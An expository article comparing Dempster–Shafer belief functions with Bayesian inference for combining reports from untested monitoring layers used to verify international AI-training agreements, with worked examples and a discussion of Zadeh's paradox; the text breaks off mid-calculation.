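# Dempster–Shafer and Bayesian methods for combining evidence from untested monitoring layers

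## The task: combining reports from layers that have never met a violator

Dempster–Shafer theory and Bayesian inference are mathematical frameworks for combining evidence from several sources into a single judgment. Bayesian inference represents every uncertainty as a probability and updates it with Bayes' rule. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, uses belief functions instead. A belief function can assign part of the weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them, so it can represent ignorance without treating those possibilities as equally likely.

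The choice between the two methods may matter for verifying an international agreement on AI. Suppose that several states agree not to train AI models above a certain size. A verifier, perhaps an international inspectorate, monitors each party's data centres through signed records from the chips, power meters and visits by inspectors. Some of these channels raise an alarm and others don't, and the verifier has to judge how likely it is that the party is cheating. None of the channels has ever been tested on a state that was breaking such an agreement. Engineers can find out how often each one raises a false alarm, but how often it would detect a real violation is largely a guess.

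### The proposed layers

A monitoring layer is one source of evidence about compliance that ends in one of two reports, an alarm or a clear. A detailed inventory comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who describe six. (They use the word "layer" more demandingly, for a set of similar mechanisms that covers the whole job, from checking declared training runs to ruling out hidden data centres.)

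The first of the six layers is hardware attestation, which takes place inside the AI chips. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and that software can sign certificates stating which code and data produced a result. An alarm here would be a certificate that is missing or that contradicts what the party declared. Two more layers use separate devices attached to the chips: network taps, which log a sample of the data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which record physical quantities such as power draw. Analysts then compare the readings with the declared work. The last three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Variants keep appearing, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, places the monitoring at the data centre's connection to the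 outside world instead of at individual chips or servers.

Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared data centres as a supplement to these six, but most proposals give inspectors a larger role. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and records which measures each includes.

| Measure | What it would check | Proposals that include it, of eight |
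|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | Chips and equipment, in person | 7 |
| Whistleblower protections | What staff know | 5 |
| Power consumption monitoring | Electricity use that points to a hidden facility | 5 |
| On-chip mechanisms | Records that the chips themselves produce | 4 |
| Off-chip mechanisms | Power and network traffic, through external devices | 4 |

A future verifier would probably have several monitoring layers, and their combined value depends on whether they fail independently. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", with "substantial redundancy", and hold that any one of them, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues give a numerical example of the benefit in *Verification for International AI Governance*. If a violator has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another,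 the chance of getting past both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, assuming the two mechanisms' weaknesses are unrelated.

That is a strong assumption. Harack and colleagues warn that a competent state with unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines every form of hardware governance, a weakness that several layers share. Baker and colleagues point out that if violators could train AI across thousands of consumer devices, the on-chip layer and both off-chip layers would lose effectiveness at the same time. Layers can also support each other. Staff who learn of an attempt to tamper with the chips may report it, so the whistleblower layer protects the attestation layer. This strengthens the system, but it also makes the two layers' results dependent on each other.

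### How far anyone has built or tested them

Inspection is the layer closest to use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, writes in its *Summary* of a 2024 study by two of its researchers that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with current technology. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology either, but they might not work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. Harack and colleagues assume that such programmes are useful in relatively open settings like academic research but not for militaries or secret government projects.

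The technical layers are further from ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips with some attestation features are already on the market, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot that ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But that pilot had willing partners, and Baker and colleagues see reasons to think the current features are hackable. They note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Overall, they judge that the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

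Forecasts of that progress vary widely. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives its experts' estimates for hardware-based verification between states, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

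In 2026 the field produced laboratory results and prototypes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response, and suggests that they could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. No field pilot of a treaty-monitoring layer at a working data centre has turned up in the year's news coverage or research papers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing such mechanisms in enforcing US export controls before a wider agreement depends on them. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 1, 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concluded that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". On that view, a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying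 on inspectors and satellites.

### What a compliant site can teach

Two numbers describe how a layer behaves. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the layer alarms when the party complies. The detection rate, d, is the probability that it alarms when the party violates.

Engineers can measure f by running the layer at sites they know to be compliant, such as data centres under the verifier's own control, and counting the monitoring periods in which it raises an alarm. If it does so in 50 of 1,000 periods, f is about 0.05, plus or minus 0.014 at 95% confidence. More periods would narrow the margin.

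The alarm record from compliant periods does not depend on the detection rate, d. If the periods are independent, the probability of seeing k alarms in n compliant periods is proportional to f^k × (1 − f)^(n−k), where f is the false-alarm rate. A layer that catches 99% of violations and a layer that catches 1% will therefore build up the same kind of record on compliant sites if their false-alarm rates are equal, no matter how many periods are observed.

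The extreme case is a power meter whose alarm wire has been cut. It never raises a false alarm at a compliant site, so f = 0, and no working meter can have a lower false-alarm rate. But it would also stay silent at a site where the party trained a forbidden model continuously.

Kimpson (2026) reports measurements from a similar case in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a high-end AI chip, and fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, which meant idling and ordinary running of an AI model. The monitor split the signal into five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unlike the permitted work. On the test day, Kimpson staged 188 scored bursts of forbidden training among the permitted work, and the monitor detected all of them,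 with a median delay of three seconds. Its false-positive rate per window was 0.6% while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it idled.

Kimpson then ran a wrongly calibrated version of the monitor over the same recordings, and it missed all 188 bursts. On the permitted work it raised no alarms, while the correctly calibrated monitor had raised one. An inspector who had only the records from permitted work would have slightly preferred the wrongly calibrated monitor, because its failure showed only on known examples of training.

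As recently as April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting AI training from power use. Kimpson's results partly fill that gap, but a treaty verifier could not assume the same detection rate of 188 out of 188. The experiment used one chip and a small model, Kimpson staged the violations, and no operator adapted the disguise to the detector. The last limitation matters most, because d depends on what the violator does and is not a fixed property of the device. Kimpson cites an earlier classifier by Rahman and Tajdari that reached 98% accuracy in ordinary tests, but whose detection rate for training fell to 43% under one disguise it had not been fitted to. How well staged violations stand in for real ones is a separate question. Here, a layer counts as untested until it has run on a real violator, however long it has run on compliant sites.

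### Bayes' rule, and the number it needs

Bayes' rule shows exactly where the missing rate does its damage. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of violation before any layer reports. It is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability of 0.10 becomes 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

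The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the report is under violation than under compliance. It is d/f for an alarm and (1 − d)/(1 − f) for a clear.

If a layer has f = 0.05 and we assume for now that d = 0.9, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18. With a prior of 0.10, an alarm raises the odds of violation from 1/9 to 18/9, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 2/3, or about 67%. This is lower than the layer's 90% detection rate because compliance was nine times as probable as violation to begin with, so false alarms still make up a third of all alarms. A clear from the same layer has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.95, about 0.105, and lowers the probability of violation from 10% to 1.2%.

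With the prior again at 0.10, the same arithmetic gives very different answers for the dead sensor and for a device that alarms at random in 5% of periods, whatever the party does.

| Device | f | d | Probability of violation after an alarm | Probability of violation after a clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working layer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 67% | 1.2% |
| Random alarm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% | 10% |
| Dead sensor | 0 | 0 | it never alarms | 10% |

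Results from compliant sites cannot distinguish the working layer from the random alarm, since both have f = 0.05. An alarm from the working layer should send inspectors to the site, but a random alarm should not change anyone's assessment. Clears from the two layers also differ in their value as evidence. This is less obvious and perhaps more dangerous, because a long run of clears feels reassuring even if the instrument could not have reported anything else.

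For any untested layer, then, the verifier knows the denominators of the likelihood ratios, f and 1 − f, but not the numerators, d and 1 − d. A Bayesian can guess d, put a probability distribution over it, or calculate the answer for every value that seems possible. Dempster–Shafer theory starts from a different kind of quantity.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Let V stand for "the party violates" and C for "the party complies". A probability distribution divides all its weight between V and C. A mass function can also put weight on the set {V, C}, to represent evidence that does not distinguish between the two. Formally, a mass function m gives each non-empty set of hypotheses a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The weight on a set is not divided among its members.

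Suppose that a whistleblower hands over what seems to be a log of a secret training run. The verifier considers three possibilities. The log may be genuine and show a forbidden run, and the verifier gives this a weight of 0.6. It may be genuine but misread, and in fact show that permitted work filled the chips' whole schedule, which gets 0.1. Or somebody may have made it up, in which case it has no bearing on what the party did. That gets the remaining 0.3. The mass function is

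m({V}) = 0.6, m({C}) = 0.1, m({V, C}) = 0.3.

The belief in a hypothesis A, written Bel(A), is the total mass that implies A, or the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie inside A. Its plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass compatible with A, or the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A. Belief in violation is therefore 0.6. Its plausibility is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, because a made-up log is compatible with a violation that happened anyway. For compliance, the belief is 0.1 and the plausibility is 0.4.

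The plausibility of violation is always 1 minus the belief in compliance, here 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. It exceeds the belief in violation by 0.3, which is the weight the evidence leaves uncommitted. If there were no weight on {V, C}, the two values would be equal and the mass function would be an ordinary probability distribution. The vacuous mass function puts all its weight on {V, C}, which gives violation a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A probability of 0.5 is a much stronger claim, since it would justify an even bet.

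The theory is attractive for untested layers because a verifier who does not know how much an alarm should count can leave weight on {V, C} instead of inventing a detection rate. Dempster's rule merges several sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. But somebody still has to decide how much weight to put on {V} after an alarm with f = 0.05 and no known d, and the definitions do not specify it.

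### Two cases to carry through both methods

In the three-layer case, a verifier monitors one data centre through hardware attestation, power monitoring and inspection. Attestation raises an alarm because the chips' signed records do not match the work that the party declared. Power monitoring and inspection find nothing wrong. A software fault may have corrupted the records, or the party may have fooled the power meter and the inspectors but failed to make the chips' records match its declaration. Each layer has a false-alarm rate of f = 0.05, and all three detection rates are unknown. Methods that need a prior probability of a violation use 0.10.

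The ten-layer case has the same assumptions but more reassuring reports, since all ten layers watching the party report it clear. Ten is a reasonable number, given that Baker and colleagues list 15 supplementary mechanisms beside their six layers.

Both cases treat the layers as independent given the truth, so once we know whether the party violates, one layer's report gives no further information about another's. The reports can still agree more often than chance, since they all respond to the same facts. The assumption excludes shared causes of error, such as a power failure that disturbs two instruments at once or a method of cheating that defeats both. Real layers will have some of these, as the warnings about physical access and scattered training suggest, so independence is a simplification. It keeps the arithmetic short because the probability of a set of reports, given the truth,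 is then the product of their individual probabilities.

The numbers are also illustrative. The false-alarm rate of 0.05 does not come from field measurements of these three layers, and the prior of 0.10 is not an estimate of how any state would behave.

Under compliance, every probability can be worked out. A compliant party would produce the exact pattern of the three-layer case, an alarm from attestation and clears from the other two, with probability 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 4.5%. It would produce ten clears with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 60%. (An honest party would thus set off at least one of the ten layers 40% of the time, so a lone alarm in a large system is nothing remarkable.)

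The probabilities of these reports under violation can only be written with symbols, because detection rates can't be estimated from compliant sites. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the detection rates of attestation, power monitoring and inspection, the three-layer pattern has probability d₁ × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃) under violation. The probability of the ten clears is the product of ten such unknown factors. The task is to determine what a verifier may conclude about the party when one of the two probabilities in each likelihood ratio is unknown.

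## Describing each layer and combining the reports with Dempster's rule

To use belief functions, the verifier turns each layer's report into a mass function based on what it knows about the layer, then combines the mass functions with Dempster's rule. The combination is routine arithmetic, and the result depends almost entirely on how the verifier describes the layers. In the three-layer case, the belief in violation is 0.17 under one reasonable-looking description and 0.95 under another.

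### From witnesses to belief functions

Dempster's rule goes back to an eighteenth-century question about how far a court should believe several witnesses who may be mistaken. In 1764 the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert combined testimony with a calculation that, for two hypotheses, is the same as Dempster's rule. He sorted a witness's statements into three kinds: those that establish the truth, those that establish the opposite, and those that have no bearing on the matter because the witness spoke carelessly. Prevost and Lhuilier, in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), explain how Lambert combined two witnesses who agree. He multiplied the cases for one witness by the cases for the other, removed every combination in which one was right and the other wrong, since they could not then agree, and used the remaining cases as the new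 total. Jacob Bernoulli had earlier left the impossible combinations in, so his formula could give a positive probability to a claim that another argument had already refuted with certainty.

Dempster (1967) arrived at the general rule from statistics. He began with ordinary probabilities over one set of possibilities, let each be compatible with several answers to the question of interest, and derived a lower and an upper probability for every answer. Shafer renamed the lower probability a degree of belief, and in a 1976 book offered the calculus for everyday evidence that comes without a statistical model. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) illustrates the calculus with a coded message. We know how probable each code was but not which one the sender used, and the message means something different under each. The probability of each code becomes the mass on what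 the message means under that code.

Jürg Kohlas and Paul-André Monney's theory of hints, published as a book in 1995, keeps Dempster's underlying probabilities explicit. A hint is a piece of evidence with several possible interpretations. Each interpretation has a probability and narrows the answer to a set of possibilities. This suits monitoring well, because "the sensor was working" and "the sensor was broken" are two interpretations of the same alarm.

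### Dempster's rule, step by step

Take two mass functions, m₁ and m₂. To find the combined mass on a set A, go through every pair of sets B and D, one from each source, whose overlap is exactly A, and add up the products of their masses. Some pairs don't overlap at all, and their products add up to the conflict, K. The rule drops this mass and divides the rest by 1 − K, so that the total is 1 again:

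m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(D) over all pairs with B ∩ D = A] / (1 − K)

K = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(D) over all pairs with B ∩ D = ∅

The whistleblower's log from the earlier example had masses of 0.6 on {V}, 0.1 on {C} and 0.3 on {V, C}. Suppose an inspector also interviews an engineer at the site, who says that permitted work filled the chips' whole schedule. The verifier puts 0.5 on the engineer being honest and well informed, which would imply compliance, so this mass goes on {C}. The other 0.5 covers the possibility that the engineer was guessing or following a script. In that case the statement has no bearing on what the party did, so this mass goes on {V, C}. Multiplying each of the log's three masses by each of the interview's two gives the following six products.

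| Log | Interview: {C}, 0.5 | Interview: {V, C}, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| {V}, 0.6 | contradiction, 0.30 | {V}, 0.30 |
| {C}, 0.1 | {C}, 0.05 | {C}, 0.05 |
| {V, C}, 0.3 | {C}, 0.15 | {V, C}, 0.15 |

The conflict K is 0.30. The remaining mass is 0.30 on {V}, 0.25 on {C} and 0.15 on {V, C}. Dividing each by 1 − K = 0.70 gives 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. The interview has lowered the belief in violation from 0.60 to 0.43 and its plausibility from 0.90 to 0.64.

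With many layers there is a quicker way. For each report, let x be the mass compatible with violation, y the mass compatible with compliance, and z the mass on {V, C}, which counts towards both. Multiply the x values of all the reports to get X, and do the same for Y and Z. Then

Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in V of Bel(V) = (X − Z) / (X + Y − Z) and a plausibility of Pl(V) = X / (X + Y − Z), where the conflict among the reports is K = 1 − (X + Y − Z).

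In the example, X = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, Y = 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and Z = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. These values lead to the same answer.

Multiplying masses is legitimate only if the sources can go wrong independently. Shafer (1976) requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Pichon (2019) gives a more concrete condition in *Information correction and fusion using belief functions*. Dempster's rule follows if each source is either reliable or useless, and one source's reliability has no connection with another's. If the whistleblower and the engineer had both relied on the same mislabelled schedule, the table would count one mistake as two pieces of evidence. Both worked cases assume that the layers have no such link.

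### Recording what the verifier knows

Dempster's rule requires a mass function for each report, but a monitoring layer outputs only "alarm" or "clear". Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, provide a systematic way to convert such reports into mass functions. They start from the premise that a source's true behaviour is often unknowable, so a model of the source should record what we know and don't know about it. They describe 21 such models, each a short list of logical statements that link the report to the truth and to chance events.

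Some of the models describe devices from the previous section. The power meter with the cut alarm wire is a "naysayer", which always gives a negative report, and the device that alarms at random is a "randomizer". A layer whose false-alarm rate and detection rate are both known is an "indicator". These models are complete because they specify how the report is produced in every situation. Incomplete models don't specify this for some situations, and an untested layer needs an incomplete model.

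The least informative model, which Haenni and Hartmann call "ignorant" and label I, assumes only that the source gives some report. Every report is then vacuous, so violation has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 in both the three-layer and ten-layer cases, as if no layer existed. A verifier might have to use this model if the host country controls the equipment so fully that a false-alarm rate measured elsewhere no longer applies. Otherwise, using it means ignoring the false-alarm rate, the only number the engineers were able to measure.

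Haenni and Hartmann say the choice of model depends on the application. They don't discuss arms control, so the figures for the two cases below are new calculations using their formulas.

### Perfect or unknown

A natural first choice is the "perfect/ignorant" (PI) model. With probability ρ the layer is reliable, in which case it alarms if the party violates and reports clear if the party complies. With probability 1 − ρ it is unreliable, and we know nothing about how it produced its report. An alarm therefore puts mass ρ on {V} and 1 − ρ on {V, C}, while a clear report puts ρ on {C} and 1 − ρ on {V, C}.

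The mass 1 − ρ does not go to the opposite hypothesis, because an unreliable source may still be right. Pichon's example is a broken watch, which may show the right time, but we can't tell by looking at it whether it does.

This is the operation that Shafer introduced as discounting. In its general form, a verifier who receives a mass function m from a doubtful source picks a discount rate α and replaces m with m′:

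m′(A) = (1 − α) × m(A) for every set A other than {V, C}

m′({V, C}) = (1 − α) × m({V, C}) + α

PI is the special case in which the source assigns all its mass to one hypothesis and α = 1 − ρ. Shafer proposed the formula on intuitive grounds. Philippe Smets later derived it from the assumption that a source is either reliable or irrelevant, according to *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006).

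Suppose that the verifier sets ρ = 0.7 for every layer in the three-layer case. The alarm from attestation puts 0.7 on {V} and 0.3 on {V, C}. The two clears together leave 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on {V, C} and put the other 0.91 on {C}. Combining the alarm with the clears gives these products:

- {V}: 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063
- {C}: 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273
- {V, C}: 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027
- contradiction: 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.637

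Dividing by 1 − 0.637 = 0.363 gives a belief in violation of 0.063/0.363 = 0.174 and a plausibility of 0.090/0.363 = 0.248. The belief in compliance is 0.752. The rule has discarded almost two thirds of the mass, a step that Lotfi Zadeh criticized with a well-known counterexample.

A belief of 0.174 is the share of the surviving mass that implies a violation. Shafer rejects reading the result as "the probability of violation lies between 17% and 25%". He argues that belief functions and sets of probabilities are different theories that measure evidence against different standard examples.

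With ten layers, PI gives a still firmer answer. Ten clear reports leave a mass of only 0.3^10 on {V, C}, so the plausibility of violation is about 6 in a million. That would be conclusive for any inspectorate if we could trust the 0.7.

### Where the 0.7 came from

Nobody measured the reliability ρ = 0.7. In this model, a reliable layer alarms whenever the party cheats. So if reliability has nothing to do with whether the party is cheating, ρ = 0.7 implies a detection rate of at least 0.7. The verifier has therefore assumed a lower limit on the detection rate, even though it set out to do without that rate. The record from compliant sites gives only an upper limit on ρ. The layers report correctly there 95% of the time, so ρ can't exceed 0.95.

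The guess matters a great deal, as other reliabilities for the three-layer case show.

| Attestation | Power monitoring and inspection | Belief in violation | Plausibility | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.174 | 0.248 | 0.637 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.092 | 0.891 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.495 |

A verifier who trusts the chips more than the inspectors would conclude that a violation is probable, while one who trusts the inspectors more would conclude that compliance is nearly certain. A party disputing the verdict would challenge these two columns first.

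Mercier and colleagues say discount rates can come from expert opinion or from labelled data, meaning past cases in which the truth is known. They describe a method by Elouedi, Mellouli and Smets that fits the discount rate to such cases. For each candidate rate, the method splits the uncommitted mass equally between the hypotheses to get probabilities, and it keeps the rate whose probabilities are closest to the truth in squared error. An untested layer has labelled data only from compliant periods. If it raised alarms in 5% of those periods, the best-fitting discount rate is exactly 0.1, or a reliability of 0.9, but this number contains no information about detection.

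Pichon also covers problems with no labelled cases. In a reactor-safety project of the Nuclear Energy Agency, ten organisations gave uncertain estimates of the same plant parameters, and the analysts could not dependably tell which organisations were reliable. They first assumed that all ten were, then relaxed the assumption step by step until the estimates were compatible. For one parameter, the most plausible value had a plausibility of 0.19 if all ten were reliable, 0.81 if at least nine were, and 1 if at least eight were.

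That is sensible for ten organisations estimating the same temperature, but it works badly for monitoring layers. In the three-layer case, assuming that all three layers are reliable leads to a contradiction. If at least two are reliable, they must be the two that agree, so the verdict is compliance. The procedure is then a majority vote, in which two layers that cannot detect the violation override the one that can.

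### Known false alarms, unknown detection

Haenni and Hartmann's taxonomy contains a model that matches an untested layer exactly. They label it IR, for "ignorant/randomizer". If the party complies, the layer alarms at random with a known probability, here 0.05. If the party violates, the model leaves the report blank. (Their verbal example of a medical test belongs to the mirror-image model, and they have swapped the two, but the formulas are unambiguous.)

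To interpret a report under this model, we suppose that chance has already determined how the layer would behave at a compliant site in the current period. It would raise a false alarm with probability 0.05 and stay silent with probability 0.95. The actual report then rules out some combinations of this behavior and whether the site is compliant.

| Report received | Would alarm if the party complied (0.05) | Would stay silent if the party complied (0.95) |
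|---|---|---|
| Alarm | violation or compliance | violation |
| Clear | violation | violation or compliance |

An alarm therefore puts 0.95 on {V} and 0.05 on {V, C}, which is reasonable because the instrument rarely goes off. The bottom row is much stranger, because a clear report puts 0.05 on {V} and 0.95 on {V, C}, so a report that nothing is wrong is treated as evidence that something is wrong.

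In the three-layer case, the mass on {V, C} is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045, and all the remaining mass implies a violation. Belief in violation is therefore 0.955, and its plausibility is 1. There is no conflict, because no report puts any mass on compliance alone. The two clears slightly raise belief in a violation, whereas under PI they made compliance the more likely verdict.

The problem is that each layer that finds nothing raises the belief that the party is cheating. After ten layers find nothing, that belief is 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40. It would exceed one half after fourteen and reach 0.994 after a hundred.

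This happens because the model treats the two hypotheses differently. Under compliance, each report has a known probability, and the plausibility of compliance is multiplied by that probability each time. Under violation, any report is possible, so violation stays fully plausible whatever the layers report. Belief in violation is then 1 minus the probability that a compliant party would produce the exact record received. In the previous section, that probability was about 4.5% in the first case and about 60% in the second, so belief in violation is about 0.955 and 0.40. But any sufficiently long record is improbable in its exact details, even the most innocent one possible.

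Smets (1993), in *Belief Functions*, had already generalised Bayes' theorem to cases where we have only partial beliefs about what we would observe under each hypothesis. With a known false-alarm rate and complete ignorance about violators, that theorem gives the same masses as IR, including the 0.05 on violation after a clear report.

### The monotone-alarm assumption

The IR model assumes more ignorance about violators than most engineers would, because it allows that a violation might suppress the layer's ordinary false alarms. We usually have no reason to expect that. If loose cables or software faults set off an alarm in 5% of periods at honest sites, they should do the same at dishonest ones, and the violation can only add alarms.

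The monotone-alarm assumption is that a violation never makes an alarm less likely, so the detection rate d is at least the false-alarm rate f. In the model, an event that would cause a false alarm at a compliant site also causes an alarm at a violating one. Haenni and Hartmann mention statements of this form but leave them out of their taxonomy, so the verifier has to add this assumption.

Only one cell of the table changes, the one for a clear report and "would alarm if the party complied". It used to imply a violation but is now impossible, because the same fault would have triggered an alarm whatever the party was doing. Its mass of 0.05 disappears, and rescaling the remaining 0.95 to 1 puts all the mass on {V, C}, so a clear report is vacuous. An alarm still puts 0.95 on {V} and 0.05 on {V, C}.

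In the three-layer case, violation now has a belief of 0.95, all of it from the alarm, and a plausibility of 1. In the ten-layer case, the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 1, as they were before any reports arrived. Ten clear reports from layers that nobody has tested on a violator don't change either value, because ten devices with cut wires would have sent the same reports.

(The calculation needs slightly more than the inequality d ≥ f, which concerns only how often alarms occur. It also assumes that the same events cause the noise in both situations. This excludes no particular value of d, since any detection rate from f upwards can arise as shared noise plus some real detection.)

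The assumption fails when a violator sets off fewer alarms than an honest party, and a capable violator has good reason to do so. If each alarm brings inspectors, a state with something to hide may replace faulty sensors early and check its records twice, while an honest operator tolerates occasional faults. The violator may also feed the power meter a recording of an uneventful week, or cut the alarm wire, which reduces d to 0. A spotless record is then mildly suspicious, so IR gets the direction of the evidence right but exaggerates its strength. Even if violators never set off an alarm, ten clears are only 1/0.60, or about 1.7, times as probable from a violator as from an honest party. Data from compliant sites can't show whether the assumption holds, so the verifier has to justify it with an argument about who controls the instruments.

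The repair also leaves the effect of an alarm unchanged. An honest party sets off at least one of ten layers in 40% of periods. In those periods, the clears from the other layers have no effect, and the belief in violation is at least 0.95. With two alarms it is 0.9975. Somebody who knew that violations were rare would not accept these figures, but using that knowledge requires a prior.

### Reliability that depends on the truth

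Ordinary discounting uses the same reliability for a layer whether the party complies or violates. This is the wrong simplification for an untested layer, because engineers can measure its reliability in only one of these cases. Mercier and colleagues removed the restriction with contextual discounting, in which the verifier states a separate reliability for each hypothesis. β_C is the degree of belief that the layer is reliable if the party complies, and β_V is the degree of belief that it is reliable if the party violates.

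With two hypotheses, an alarm keeps mass β_C on {V} and a clear keeps mass β_V on {C}. The remainder goes to {V, C} in both cases. The subscripts are crossed because a report supports one hypothesis by ruling out the other. An alarm rules out compliance, so its strength depends on how reliable the layer is when the party complies. A clear rules out violation, so its strength depends on how reliable the layer is during a violation. If the two reliabilities are equal, the result is ordinary discounting again.

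Pichon describes the same operation in terms of a source that sometimes wrongly excludes a possibility. A layer that the violator has fooled wrongly excludes violation, while a layer with a loose cable wrongly excludes compliance. These faults are separate and need not be equally common.

For an untested layer, the compliant sites justify β_C = 0.95 but not any positive β_V, so a cautious verifier sets β_V to 0. An alarm then gives a belief in violation of 0.95 and a clear is vacuous, as under the monotone-alarm assumption. The anomaly of the ten clears cannot arise, because this scheme treats an unreliable report as irrelevant, never as evidence against the hypothesis it appears to support.

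Contextual discounting also lets the verifier see how much the result depends on the missing number. In the table, β_C stays at 0.95 while β_V varies for all layers together.

| β_V | Three-layer case: belief in violation | Three-layer case: plausibility | Ten-layer case: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.028 |
| 0.7 | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.000006 |
| 0.9 | 0.160 | 0.168 | 0.0000000001 |

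In the row for 0.7, the clears have the same strength as in the earlier calculation with PI. The alarm's strength is now 0.95, based on its false-alarm record, instead of a guessed 0.7. This change alone raises the belief in violation from 0.174 to 0.631. The earlier calculation therefore understated the alarm because it left out the only measurement available.

As β_V rises, the three-layer verdict moves from near-certain violation to probable compliance. The ten-layer values fall faster, and a β_V of just 0.3 brings the plausibility of violation below 3%. Since a reliable layer alarms during a violation, β_V is a lower limit on the detection rate. A verifier who wants any reassurance from clears has to claim such a limit and defend it.

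Fitting β_V to data from compliant sites would be worse than guessing its value. Mercier and colleagues propose choosing the reliabilities that bring the plausibility of the true hypothesis closest to 1 and that of the false one closest to 0. If every case in the data is compliant, and the layer has given at least one alarm and one clear, the best fit is β_V = 1 and β_C = 0. A verifier using those values would treat every clear as proof of compliance and ignore every alarm.

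## When layers contradict each other: Zadeh's example and the replies to it

In the three-layer case with a reliability of 0.7 throughout, Dempster's rule discarded almost two thirds of the mass as contradictory. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, used an example in a 1979 memo to argue that rescaling the remaining mass can produce absurd conclusions, and researchers have argued about it since. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) still treats the example as a "critical failure" in how Dempster–Shafer theory handles conflict. But most of the trouble comes from the rule's inputs, and a Bayesian who multiplies the same numbers reaches the same absurd conclusion.

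### Two doctors and a tumour

Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies each of the first doctor's masses by each of the second's.

| First doctor | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumour, 0.01 |
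|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, 0.99 | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
| Tumour, 0.01 | contradiction, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

The contradictions add up to K = 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is all on the tumour, and dividing it by 1 − K = 0.0001 gives a belief of 1. The combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, even though both doctors thought one very unlikely.

*An Introduction to the DSm Theory* replaces the two small masses with arbitrary small positive numbers, and the combined belief in the shared diagnosis is still 1. For example, if each doctor had allowed one chance in a million for a tumour, the combined belief in a tumour would be 1.

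A verifier could run into the same pattern. Suppose it considers three possibilities for a data centre: the party is complying, it is running hidden training on the site's chips, or it has diverted some chips to another site. From the power data, the verifier assigns 0.99 to compliance and 0.01 to diverted chips. From the attestation records, it assigns 0.99 to hidden training and 0.01 to diverted chips. The arithmetic is the same as for the doctors, so the verifier becomes certain that the party has diverted chips, although it assigned that possibility only 0.01 from each source.

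### The same numbers under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule would not have protected the verifier. Suppose we treat the doctors' numbers as likelihoods, so that the first doctor's findings are 99 times as probable under meningitis as under a tumour, and impossible under concussion. With equal priors, the probability of each disease is proportional to the product of its two likelihoods:

- meningitis: 0.99 × 0 = 0
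- concussion: 0 × 0.99 = 0
- tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

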